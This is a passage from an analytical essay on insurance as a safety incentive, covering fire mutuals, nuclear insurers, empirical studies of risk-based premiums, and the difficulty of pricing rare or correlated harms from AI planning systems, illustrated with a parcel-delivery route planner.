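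Many large fires had trivial causes. Broken lanterns had started so many that the company examined every type in use, found none that was safe, and spent five years helping a manufacturer develop a better one. Some machine oils gave off flammable vapor, and nearly a quarter of one sample evaporated in ten hours at the temperature of a hot bearing. The company threatened to warn its members against the makers, who then improved their oils. Several members told Atkinson that they saved more on oil over the next two years than they paid for insurance. The safer choice was also cheaper for them, so the performance gap was negative.

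Some owners bought cheap fire hose and hung it up "to satisfy the insurance inspectors", and much of it proved worthless in a fire. Their objective had become passing the inspection, a proxy for fire safety. The mutuals responded by designating approved types of hose that anyone could recognize.

The most important safeguard was the automatic sprinkler, which releases water when a fire heats it. Henry Parmelee, a Connecticut piano maker, patented one in 1874 to pay less for insurance. Factories across New England installed more than 200,000 of them within eight years, according to Today in Connecticut History's *A Piano Maker’s Play to Cut Insurance Rates Nets Him Millions* (2025). Atkinson feared that the mutuals would fail without sprinklers, because mills were getting bigger and their machines faster. From 1880 he pushed to make sprinklers a condition of cover whatever they cost, although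 two of his fellow insurers firmly opposed them. More than half of the installation was complete within ten years and all of it within twenty.

A discount alone might have taken too long to cover the cost of sprinklers. In 1878 the Boston company collected $366,000 in premiums on $43 million of insurance, or about $850 for every $100,000. Suppose that sprinklers for a $100,000 mill cost $3,000. A one-third discount would save the owner about $280 a year, so recovering the cost would take more than ten years. Even if the insurance were free, it would take three and a half years. An owner who also counted the months of lost production after a fire would have expected sprinklers to pay for themselves much sooner.

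A mill pays for its sprinklers once, and they don't slow down the looms, so the savings eventually cover the cost. The parcel company's cautious planner costs money every year, so it will never pay for itself if it saves less than that each year.

Sprinklers do resemble mild optimization in that they can help even when nobody foresaw the danger. The mutuals suffered their largest loss at a mill that had sprinklers in only some of its rooms. The fire began in the wooden casing around an engine cylinder, and the mutuals had never recorded another fire with that cause. Atkinson's rule was to put a sprinkler wherever one would fit, especially where a fire seemed impossible.

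Inspectors also needed a quick way to tell good equipment from bad. In 1886 the mutuals set up a laboratory to test sprinklers and other devices, according to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*. Electricity then created new fire hazards, and insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories, which began work in Chicago in 1894. It researched the risks, wrote standards and certified products, as Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. All three have worked for the AI insurer AIUC.

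Underwriters Laboratories issued its first standard in 1903, for tin-covered wooden fire doors. One of the mutuals' heaviest losses had occurred when an iron door warped and let the fire through. An inspector checking a certified door only had to look for the label. Underwriters Laboratories later relied on fees from manufacturers, which creates the same conflict of interest that Weil sees in AI certifiers. However, insurers that trusted its labels would have lost money if its tests had become lenient.

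Atkinson reports that none of the mutuals had to ask its members for extra money in the 50 years to 1900. This partly reflects their choice of members, since an insurer can lower its losses by dropping bad mills without preventing any fires. Paper mills provide stronger evidence of prevention. They had burned far more than other mills, so the mutuals charged them higher rates and pressed their owners to rebuild. In the ten years to 1900, Atkinson's company had no loss above $5,000 on any paper mill. Some of the improvement across all mills would have happened anyway, for example because electric light replaced lamps. But the insurers' engineers had developed or tested so much of the new equipment that it's hard to separate the effect of insurance from that of better engineering.

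### Nuclear plants

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for an insurer to learn much from claims. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of 23 companies in 2019, covers US plants' liability to the public, which federal law limits. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress, explains that ANI has to set prices mainly by judgment. ANI contributed much of the report's discussion of insurance.

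Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) inspect nuclear plants and recommend improvements, according to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the industry's own institute also inspect the plants. The premium depends on the reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. To assess operating history, ANI compares each reactor's radioactive releases, regulatory record and abnormal events with those of the other reactors, then applies a credit or charge called the *engineering rating factor*. Size and location usually affect the premium more than this factor does, and an operator can do little about either once the plant is running.

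In 2019 the average premium for a site with one reactor was $987,000. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report a maximum swing of roughly 40 percent for nuclear insurance, which would be about $395,000 for such a site. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so the entire swing would cover about ten hours of lost revenue. An operator that closes a reactor for a few days to investigate a strange reading must therefore have some reason other than its premium.

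ANI also puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve and returns part of it ten years later if the industry has had few claims. In 2018 it returned about 92 percent of what it had set aside in 2008. Because the refund depends on claims across the whole industry, a plant's own caution has little effect on it, but an accident at one plant could cost all the others money.

Damage to the plant can cost much more than claims by the public. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the liability pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC, while the cleanup cost roughly $1 billion. The NRC now requires each reactor site to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the industry, provides it.

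Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) employs engineers to prevent losses. If it runs short of money, it can demand ten times the annual premium from each member. It has never done so, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*, but the possibility gives every member a financial interest in the safety of the other members' plants.

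NEIL also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. The industry created INPO after a presidential panel on Three Mile Island recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO's inspection teams include staff from other plants, so people with control-room experience often inspect the control rooms.

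An operator that left INPO would risk losing its NEIL policy, and without that policy it would have trouble meeting the NRC's insurance rule. INPO can also put pressure on operators more directly. It normally keeps its findings confidential, but Trout describes a case in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings, so INPO passed them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

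Three Mile Island is still the only significant US nuclear accident to have led to liability claims. That is encouraging, but one accident is too few to show whether the inspections worked. Meanwhile, US reactors went from generating less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 to about 90 percent by the early 2000s, so the industry as a whole doesn't seem to have given up production for safety. An unplanned shutdown costs money and can be a sign of danger, so preventing one helps both production and safety.

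INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for this. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, some owners closed their weaker plants, and competitive electricity markets began to reward output. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO's leaders credited self-regulation before the commission that investigated the 2010 BP oil spill. The commission was less confident in self-regulation. Its *Changing Business as Usual* concludes that offshore drillers won't reduce risk enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone isn't enough either.

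An insurer that set premiums by injury rates might have given BP a discount for the wrong reason. The company said it had cut injury rates and spills by about 75 percent since 1999, but during that period an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators found that BP had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding slips and sprains, rather than control of major hazards.

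Devanney worries, conversely, that INPO makes nuclear power too expensive because it considers only safety. He points out that its chief executive's 36 pages of testimony to Congress in 2019 never mentioned cost. Inspectors who are blamed for accidents but not for lost output do have a reason to demand too many precautions. A mutual insurer is less prone to this than a stock company because its members pay for the precautions they impose on each other.

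### Inspecting an optimizer

A boiler inspector could tap the plates with a hammer, or fill the boiler with cold water and raise the pressure to check for leaks. An insurer can't find a flaw in an AI planner's objective this way, but it can test for the flaw's effects, such as schedules that force drivers to speed. Such a test detects only the harms that somebody thought to measure, whereas a sprinkler reacts to heat from any cause.

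Boiler insurers could study thousands of dangerous defects every year, so they could learn what was going wrong without waiting for explosions. ANI looks at abnormal events for the same reason. The parcel company's equivalents, such as speeding and missed breaks, would appear in its logs every day. Without such warning signs, an insurer has little evidence for judging risk. In a rating plan for nuclear property, the actuarial paper *Nuclear Property Insurance* gives full weight to past losses within normal limits but at most half weight to those above them.

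Corrosion takes months to weaken a boiler, and sprinklers stay where they are installed, so an insurer could learn a lot about the next three months from a quarterly inspection. An optimizer's settings, however, can change overnight. Boiler inspection had a similar weakness, because the operators who overloaded their safety valves could do so as soon as the inspector left. But software is easier to monitor between visits. The parcel company could send its planner's settings and results to the insurer every night, provided that nobody at the company could edit them first.

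Insurers are more likely to pay for prevention if they have few competitors. Trout argues that in a competitive market, rivals can copy the research, and customers can take the advice and then buy cover elsewhere. Hartford had no American competitor for its first 17 years, the factory mutuals shared their inspectors, and ANI has no rival in nuclear liability insurance. Mutuals have a further advantage because their members keep the money that prevention saves. A stock company's customers may doubt that they will receive any of those savings, as Allen did after his insurer turned him down.

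In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) recommends that a single specialist insurer, preferably a mutual, cover the major AI developers against catastrophes, and expects governments would have to make the insurance compulsory. Trout's employer, AIUC, didn't fund the research. Trout also cites skeptics, including the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who have documented insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance.

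A mutual could help delivery companies too. Ten fleets the size of the parcel company's could split the $1.35 million cost of the trial described earlier and pay $135,000 each. But sharing would be harder for them than it was for the American utilities that founded INPO, most of which had a territory to themselves and could share what they learned without losing business. Delivery companies compete for the same customers, and one might refuse to let a rival's engineers examine its planner, so the mutual would probably have to hire outsiders.

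Inspection is also much easier to afford on a large policy. If an insurer spent 2 percent of the premium on testing planners, it would have $160,000 a year for the parcel company with 1,230 vans, but $650 for a company with five. A laboratory could test a vendor's planner once for all the small fleets that use it, as Underwriters Laboratories did with fire doors. But a planner, unlike a fire door, can change after it is tested. The vendor could update it a week later, and each fleet could choose a more aggressive setting than the one the laboratory tried.

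## What studies find about insurance and accident rates

Boilers, mills and nuclear plants became safer while insurers were inspecting them, but engineering and regulation improved at the same time. Economists have since compared similar businesses or drivers with different insurance terms, which makes the effect of insurance easier to isolate. Accidents tended to fall where premiums depended on something the customer could change and the insurer could check. Where careful and careless customers paid the same, insurance did little for safety and may have made it worse.

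### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence comes from gas stations. Underground steel tanks corrode, and leaking fuel can contaminate drinking water. In the late 1980s the US government began requiring tank owners to show that they could pay for a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund that covered owners for a flat fee, typically about $100 per tank per year, whether the tank was new or rusting. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

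Private insurers charged according to risk. One large insurer's base prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and a past leak added 10 to 20 percent. Some insurers wouldn't cover the worst old tanks.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used records on about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003. After the switch, Michigan's yearly rate fell from 6.51 to 2.56 leaks per 100 sites, while the rate in Illinois fell from 5.23 to 2.82. Michigan's drop was larger by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites, or 23 percent of its original rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

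About half of the extra improvement came from Michigan stations that stayed open throughout, which got rid of more of their old tanks than Illinois stations did. The other half came from closures. The two states lost a similar share of their stations, but Michigan's leakiest ones closed sooner.

The premiums gave owners a good reason to replace old tanks early. If a station had three 25-year-old tanks, replacing them a year early would cut that year's premium by about $3,300, while waiting would save the owner roughly $2,700, mostly in interest. By contrast, the 15 percent discount for the parcel company with 1,230 vans would cover less than half the cost of the cautious planner.

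The true effect may be smaller than the headline figure. Michigan's tanks were older and leaked more to begin with, so the state had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as the rate in Illinois, it would have reached 3.5 per 100 sites. Measured against that figure, the switch still prevented about 2,000 leaks in eight years. Owners might also have hidden some leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues doubt this happened much, since failing to report a leak could cost $11,000 a day and buyers normally test the soil before taking over a site.

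The study compares two kinds of insurance, so it doesn't show that insured stations leak less than uninsured ones. Insured stations might still leak less, because an uninsured station could avoid paying for a bad leak by going bankrupt. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that fines work poorly on small firms for this reason.

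### Drivers who let their insurer watch

Car insurers can't normally see how their customers drive. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a US insurer that offered new customers a discount for plugging a tracking device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and hard braking, and the insurer used the results to adjust later premiums. The data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

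Jin and Vasserman compared each monitored driver's claims during and after monitoring, then subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same months. They found that drivers had about 30 percent fewer claims while they were monitored. This change in behavior explained 64 percent of the gap in claims between the two groups in the first six months. The rest arose because safer drivers were more likely to sign up. An insurer that attributed the whole gap to monitoring would have overestimated its effect by more than half.

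Drivers went back to their old habits once the device was gone, but their scores still predicted their risk. In the following six months, the fifth of drivers with the best scores were 60 percent safer than people who had declined monitoring, and the fifth with the worst scores were 40 percent riskier.

An insurer would learn much less from a similar six-month test of a planner. A driver's score predicts later crashes because the same person is still driving, but the parcel company could change its planner's setting the day after the test.

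The drivers responded strongly to a modest reward, since monitoring lowered the average renewal premium by only about 7 percent. Braking gently takes little effort, and the device could beep when drivers did something that would lower their score, so money may not have been the only reason they changed. The participants were also volunteers. Only 10 to 20 percent of new customers completed the program, and those who stayed out may have been less willing or able to drive differently.

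### Workers' compensation and hidden injuries

Workers' compensation has long used experience rating, which rewards employers for having fewer claims. An employer can reduce claims by preventing injuries, but also by keeping injured workers from claiming.

*Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) followed 14,757 California employers whose rating had just gone from better than average to worse than average for their industry. By the third year, claims had fallen 8 percent more at these employers than at others with experience rating, and claims involving time off work had fallen 11 percent more. Claims often return to normal after a bad year even if nobody does anything, so the study measured the change from a later year, which removes most, though perhaps not all, of the effect of luck. The study comes from the bureau that calculates California's ratings,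 which has an interest in finding that they work.

The same study reports that claims fell 17 percent more at employers who received their first rating than at similar employers without one, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Among employers whose rating worsened, medium-sized ones improved the most, by 8 percent, compared with 5 percent for large ones and 2 percent for small ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small employers lack the money for safety measures, while many large ones already pay for their workers' injuries through large deductibles. The parcel company is probably more like the large employers.

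Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury (2012), in *Experience Rating Workers’ Compensation Insurance*, studied small California employers just above and below the size at which experience rating begins. Their preliminary results showed an 8 to 16 percent reduction in injury costs by the third year. WorkCompCentral, a trade publication, later reported a figure of 6 to 9 percent from the resulting RAND study.

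Neuhauser and colleagues argue that employers prevented injuries rather than hiding them. An employer who hides injuries would mostly hide cheap ones, which would raise the average cost of the remaining claims, but that average didn't change. By their figures, a single $3,700 claim could add about $12,000 to a small employer's premiums over three years, so an employer might be tempted to pay the doctor's bill quietly and save thousands of dollars.

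They also found that insurers rarely adjust small employers' premiums unless the rules require it. A $10,000 claim raised the premium by about 16 percent for employers with experience rating, but by only about 0.5 percent for those without it.

Evidence from Canada is less encouraging. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating focuses on post-injury practices, IWH study suggests* (2012) describes a study of 21,558 firms in Ontario. Firms whose premiums depended more on their own claims had fewer claims for lost working time, but no fewer for permanent impairment. They also had more denied claims, which can happen when employers appeal. Permanent injuries are hard to conceal, so claims for them should also have fallen if these workplaces had become much safer.

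Some of these firms may have helped injured people by finding them lighter work, while others may have pushed them to come back too early. It isn't possible to tell from the study which firms did which. Results were similar in British Columbia after it introduced modest experience rating in 1986. Minor claims became less frequent, but costs didn't change for most types of claim, according to *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs* (2006). The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating* cites a later study in the province, which found that many injured workers never claim, although workers can have their own reasons for not claiming.

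The parcel company would find it hard to hide a crash that injures a cyclist, because the cyclist has no reason to keep quiet. But a driver who hurts his back while rushing up a staircase may not report it, for fear of losing his job. If the company's premiums depended heavily on drivers' claims, some of the apparent benefit of a cautious planner could come from injuries going unreported.

### Car insurance and road deaths

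Car insurance offers a test of moral hazard. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, examined all 50 US states and Washington, D.C., from 1970 to 1998, when many states were making car insurance compulsory. They looked at changes in the number of uninsured drivers that resulted from the new laws. Simply comparing states would be misleading, because dangerous roads might lead people to buy insurance.

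The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by about 2.4 percentage points. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that road deaths rise by 2 percent for each percentage point drop in that share, which implies that people drive less carefully once an insurer will pay for the damage. Moral hazard could be stronger in an operations department than among drivers, because a manager who chooses an aggressive planner doesn't risk their own life as a careless driver does.

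However, the estimate lost statistical significance when Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the four years around each law. They also found no clear change in deaths when they measured the effect of the laws directly. They attribute this to people who stayed uninsured, now illegally, driving more carefully and offsetting some of the harm. *On the Road Again*, which covers 1982 to 2006, finds more road deaths where states raised the minimum amount of cover, which supports the moral hazard explanation.

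Cohen and Dehejia also studied no-fault laws, under which each driver's own insurer pays for injuries and victims have less right to sue. They estimate that these laws increased traffic deaths by about 6 percent. Earlier studies had conflicting results, partly because states usually adopted no-fault and compulsory insurance together and nobody had separated their effects. If the estimate is right, the threat of a lawsuit makes drivers more careful even when most are insured.

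### Less liability, same amount of harm

Preventing accidents is only one way for an insurer to pay out less and make more money. If tougher lawyers reduced the average payout on the parcel company's 246 yearly crashes by 15 percent, the company and its insurer would together save about $1.1 million a year before legal fees. They would save this without slowing any vans or reducing the number of people hurt.

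Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that cyber insurance often fails to reward companies for better security, and that AI insurance could have the same problem. Cyber insurers mostly assess customers with long questionnaires, which can show that a company uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) but often not whether it has set this up properly. Brokers and customers resist closer checks, and an insurer that insists on them may lose business to one that doesn't. So insurers mostly set premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, and a company that spends more on security often pays no less for insurance.

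After a breach, insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation, and those lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because a victim could use the record in court. Insurers then lose some of the evidence they need to learn from claims which precautions work and to price the next policy. The jump in ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

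The same conflict could arise over the parcel company's logs. The underwriter needs them as proof of caution, but they could also help a crash victim in court. If the defense lawyers keep the underwriter from getting the logs, it has no basis for the discount.

Directors' and officers' insurance, which covers a company's leaders when shareholders sue them, has a similar record. For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), the law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people across this market and found that insurers did almost nothing to monitor how companies were run once a policy had begun, even though insurers would bear much of the cost of misconduct. In their view, this is because managers don't want to be monitored, and they choose the policy while shareholders pay for it. An operations manager whose bonus depends on parcels per hour would have the same reason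 to prefer an insurer that does little monitoring.

Many cyber insurers refuse to cover a company that lacks basic controls such as multi-factor authentication, encryption and firewalls. This is useful because an insurer can set such a requirement without a precise estimate of risk, and it can influence a company that would ignore a small discount. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers often lack good evidence about which controls work best. That is a fair criticism of a long checklist, but an insurer hardly needs years of claims data to refuse to cover a company whose AI planner regularly schedules shifts that nobody can finish without speeding.

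### Small accidents and catastrophes

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz call the idea that insurers can reduce harm the "regulation thesis". Scholars agree that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but disagree about how often their efforts outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates, and for which risks.

Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. Customers stop buying a product that injures them, so the company already loses sales when it harms them, but bystanders can't punish it this way. Managers also tend to be overconfident about disasters they have never experienced, and a company that could never pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent it. An insurer with its own money at stake could correct these problems. By this reasoning, insurers have less to add where accidents are small and frequent, because companies already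 learn from them.

Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers could gather enough data on self-driving car crashes to predict them fairly well. They are much more doubtful about harms that are rare, hard to observe or constantly changing, including most harms from AI agents. They also worry that a single failure could harm so many customers at once that insurers couldn't pay the claims.

Both arguments can be right, because Trout describes where companies most need correcting, while Schwarcz and Wolff describe where insurers can correct them, and these are often different places. To close the gap, Trout would require the biggest AI developers to carry catastrophe cover. Schwarcz and Wolff would start by making companies report incidents, so that insurers and regulators can learn from them. The studies of tanks, drivers and workers lend more support to Schwarcz and Wolff on this point, since they all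 concern common accidents. Trout's case rests mainly on economic theory and examples from other industries.

The parcel company's crashes fall somewhere between the two. They injure bystanders, who can't take their business elsewhere, and they are frequent enough for an insurer to count.

### From tanks and drivers to planners

The fuel-tank study suggests that an insurer can change behavior by charging for a visible cause of accidents before they happen. Premiums could depend on a planner's setting, or on the share of its shifts that require speeding, as they depended on a tank's age in Michigan. But the insurer would have to check a planner much more often than a tank, and it could lose customers to rivals that didn't check.

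If the parcel company responded to experience rating as the Californian employers did, its crashes would fall by about 8 percent, or 20 a year. The fully cautious planner would prevent about 62. Setting the planner a third of the way toward full caution would also prevent roughly 20. That costs only $0.3 million a year and is worth doing if the insurance discount rises with the setting. The Californian figure is for workplace injuries, not van crashes, so the match between the two estimates is partly a coincidence. Still, it seems reasonable to expect insurance to pay for the cheap part of the added caution but not the rest.

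The driver-monitoring result is easy to misapply. An insurer could put tracking devices in the parcel company's vans and raise the premium when drivers speed or brake hard. Private motorists can respond by leaving home earlier, but van drivers can't, because the planner sets the number of stops in each shift. If the company disciplined drivers without changing the schedule, they would be penalized both for speeding and for finishing late. The insurer would do better to score the plan as well as the driving.

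None of the studies tests whether insurance rewards protection against unforeseen harms. They cover risks that people already knew about, such as rusting steel at gas stations and speeding by drivers. A parcel company that pays for a mild optimizer does so partly to avoid accidents that haven't yet appeared in anyone's claims.

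## Why rare harms from optimizers are hard to price

An insurer can price the parcel company's ordinary crashes because there are about 246 of them a year. When a system could cause a disaster that has never happened, the insurer has no past claims to price it from, and has to decide whether the system is safe or just hasn't run long enough for the disaster to occur.

### What a clean record proves

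Suppose a chemical plant uses an optimizer to control the temperature in its tanks. Running hotter makes more product, but a bad enough mistake would cause an explosion costing $50 million. If the chance of an explosion is *p* per year, the chance of *n* independent years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The insurer can work out how large *p* would have to be for a clean record to have only a 5 percent chance. The answer is approximately

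*p* = 3 / *n*

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If 200 plants have run the optimizer for five years without an explosion, that makes 1,000 system-years, and the rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent a year. The expected cost per plant therefore lies anywhere between zero and $150,000 a year. (By the same rule, a self-driving car with a million clean miles behind it could still fail three times per million miles.)

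A discount for caution can easily be smaller than that range. Suppose a cautious version of the optimizer halves the risk and costs the plant $40,000 a year in lost output. If the original risk is 0.2 percent a year, caution prevents $50,000 of expected losses and is worth paying for. If the risk is 0.05 percent, it prevents only $12,500. A clean record has a 14 percent chance at the higher rate and a 61 percent chance at the lower one, so it favors the lower rate without ruling out the higher.

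Waiting for more evidence takes a very long time, because the insurer would need 6,000 system-years without an explosion to show that the optimizer fails less than 0.05 percent of the time. A system that only just met that standard would probably have had an explosion by then.

Rare disasters matter less to the parcel company. Its planner might fill a van with e-bike batteries because they are all going to the same address, and the van might catch fire in a tunnel. But a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a $50 million fire adds only $150,000 to the company's expected losses, while full caution costs $2.7 million. The company's discount will depend mainly on ordinary crashes. The missing evidence is a bigger obstacle for businesses like the chemical plant, where a rare disaster is the main reason to be careful.

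### When a few losses dominate the average

Even a long list of claims can mislead an insurer if losses are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few enormous ones make up a large share of the total. Suppose every van crash costs at least $5,000, and the chance that it costs more than *x* dollars is (5,000 / *x*)^1.2. The average is $30,000, as before, but half of all crashes cost less than $9,000. Crashes above $50 million account for 16 percent of the expected cost, but the parcel company would have one only about every 256 years.

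With losses like these, the company's average over a decade would be below the true $30,000 about five times in six. An insurer that relied on the record would usually charge too little, and occasionally far too much. It would also struggle to compare two planners, because one huge verdict could outweigh years of differences in how they scheduled the vans.

Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst losses from AI are growing. The notable case in 2022 involved an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. A few prominent lawsuits can't establish how common extreme losses are, but they show that past claims may be a poor guide to the size of new ones.

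### Updates and identical copies

The chemical plant's insurer may not be able to use all 1,000 system-years of data. If the vendor releases a new version every three months, the current version has run for at most 50 system-years. On that evidence alone, the explosion rate could be about 6 percent a year, for an expected cost of $3 million. That estimate is too pessimistic if the new version is nearly the same as the old one, but somebody has to judge how similar they are.

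Trout and colleagues argue that statistical models based on past losses will always lag behind AI agents. They put the cycle of development, deployment and learning from use at about eight months for agents, compared with ten years for cars. A conventional route planner probably changes more slowly than an agent, so its loss records should stay useful for longer.

The 200 plants may not count as 200 separate trials either. If they all run the same version, a flaw that appears when the clocks change will affect every plant on the same night. The number of versions matters more for such flaws than the number of plants. Five years of quarterly releases gives 20 versions, and even if all 20 are clean, 14 percent of new versions could still contain such a flaw.

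### Why ordinary tests understate the risk

An insurer could try to make up for the missing years by testing the system thousands of times. This works poorly if the tests use ordinary cases, because a wide search tends to pick plans whose scores are wrong.

Suppose one possible delivery plan in 100,000 contains a dangerous shortcut. Testers who check 10,000 random plans have a 90 percent chance of finding none, and could conclude that at most 0.03 percent of plans are dangerous. That is true of random plans, but the planner picks the highest-scoring of ten million plans each night, and about 100 of those contain the shortcut. If scores follow a bell curve and the shortcut adds three standard deviations to a plan's score, the planner will pick a dangerous plan on about two-thirds of nights. If it compared only 10,000 plans, it would do so on about 2 percent of nights.

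The underwriter should therefore test the plans that the optimizer actually picks, with the search running as hard as it will in normal use. These tests may still miss errors in the planner's model that matter only on certain days, such as when a storm closes half the roads. A limit built into the system's design could help, since it wouldn't depend on testers having tried such a day.

### One flaw at a hundred companies

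Insurers normally rely on their customers' bad luck arriving at different times. *Accumulation risk* is the chance that one cause produces losses at many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million loss. It holds enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200, and its investors want an 8 percent return on the capital they put up. Leaving out expenses, these are the results if the companies fail separately, and if one shared flaw makes them all fail together:

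| | Separate failures | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money needed for the 1-in-200 year | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per company | $122,000 | $833,000 |
| Premium if caution cuts the risk to 0.6% | $78,000 | $796,000 |

The expected loss is identical, but the shared flaw makes cover nearly seven times as expensive and almost eliminates the reward for caution. Cutting the risk by 40 percent lowers the premium by 36 percent when failures are separate, but by only 4 percent when they are shared, because the insurer still needs $1 billion in case the flaw appears.

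If the shared failure had a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, an insurer planning for the worst year in 200 could miss it. The premium would then be too low, and the insurer could go bankrupt when the flaw appeared.

Insurers have good reason to worry that a single AI failure could cause losses at many businesses at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80 percent of business deployments, and three cloud providers supply roughly 60 percent of the computing that AI agents run on. They also describe a vulnerability that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce and could have exposed customer data. But many developers keep a backup model provider, vendors patch flaws quickly, and no failure of this kind has yet caused a catastrophic loss.

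In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They consider dependence on a few model providers the clearest new problem for insurers, since most of the other threats resemble risks insurers already know. Their comparison relies on what insurers say publicly, so it can't show which claims insurers would pay.

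A parcel company with a conventional planner doesn't depend on those model providers, but it may share a planning vendor or map supplier with hundreds of other fleets. A court ruling can also raise many fleets' losses at once. If an appeals court decided that running a planner without its cautious setting was negligent, every fleet that had switched the setting off would immediately become more expensive to insure.

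### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers often judge new risks by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Five are actuarial. Losses should occur at random and often enough to estimate, the average loss should be moderate, the insurer should be able to afford the largest possible loss, and the customer shouldn't know far more about the risk than the insurer does. Two market criteria require adequate, affordable premiums and coverage limits that buyers will accept. The last two require coverage to be consistent with public policy and the law.

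The Geneva Association applied these criteria to generative AI in 2025. Its summary of the results, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), singles out three problems: the largest possible loss, the average loss and the information gap between customer and insurer. CSIS describes the same assessment but lists loss frequency instead of average loss. CSIS also gives the number of other criteria under strain as five in one place and six in another.

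The difference matters because a shortage of losses should be temporary. The full report, Geneva Association (2025), expects losses from generative AI to become frequent enough in the medium term to end that shortage. More data would let insurers measure the average loss but wouldn't make it smaller. The association calls its ratings subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion, so they shouldn't be read as a finding that generative AI is uninsurable.

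Narrow operations software raises much less concern. The Geneva Association considers traditional AI relatively insurable because it does a defined task with existing data, and because courts already know how to handle the losses. The parcel company's planner fits this description fairly well. Crashes are frequent, they cost $30,000 on average, and lawyers have argued about them for a century. Even if a language model planned the routes, its output would be a list of stops, which is unlikely to defame anyone or infringe a copyright.

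But the association's examples of traditional AI are analysis, prediction and classification. A system that classifies parcels handles whatever parcels arrive, whereas an optimizer searches for unusual plans. The information gap also remains, because the company can see its planner's settings every night and the insurer usually can't. Jia and colleagues also report that businesses that have had serious AI incidents tend to be more interested in insurance, which is consistent with adverse selection.

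### Paying extra for uncertainty

Insurers tend to charge more when they don't know the odds, even if their best estimate of the loss is the same. In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) surveyed actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers about the premiums they would set for various risks. All three groups were averse to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probability itself. The expected loss and fear of insolvency also seemed to influence them.

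Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, had asked similar questions of professional actuaries, who played consultants to a computer manufacturer. Their questionnaire answers had no financial consequences, whereas in a real market an insurer that quotes too high loses the customer. Trout notes that in a new and competitive market, insurers may even charge too little at first, to win customers and collect loss data before their rivals do.

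The extra charge can be rational. Dietz and Walker (2017) model an insurer that maximizes profit while keeping its risk of ruin acceptably low. If experts disagree about that risk, the insurer may need to hold more capital, and customers pay for it through a higher premium.

Pricing at the top of a risk range can penalize a company for switching to a safer system. Suppose experts put the annual risk from the chemical plant's old optimizer at between 0.08 and 0.12 percent, a narrow range because many plants have used it for a long time. They put the risk from the new, cautious one at between zero and 0.15 percent. The middle of the second range is lower, so the cautious optimizer is probably safer. But an insurer that prices at the top of each range will charge $60,000 for the old one and $75,000 for the new one. The plant would pay the higher premium until someone narrowed the new optimizer's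 range.

### What the AI loss data show

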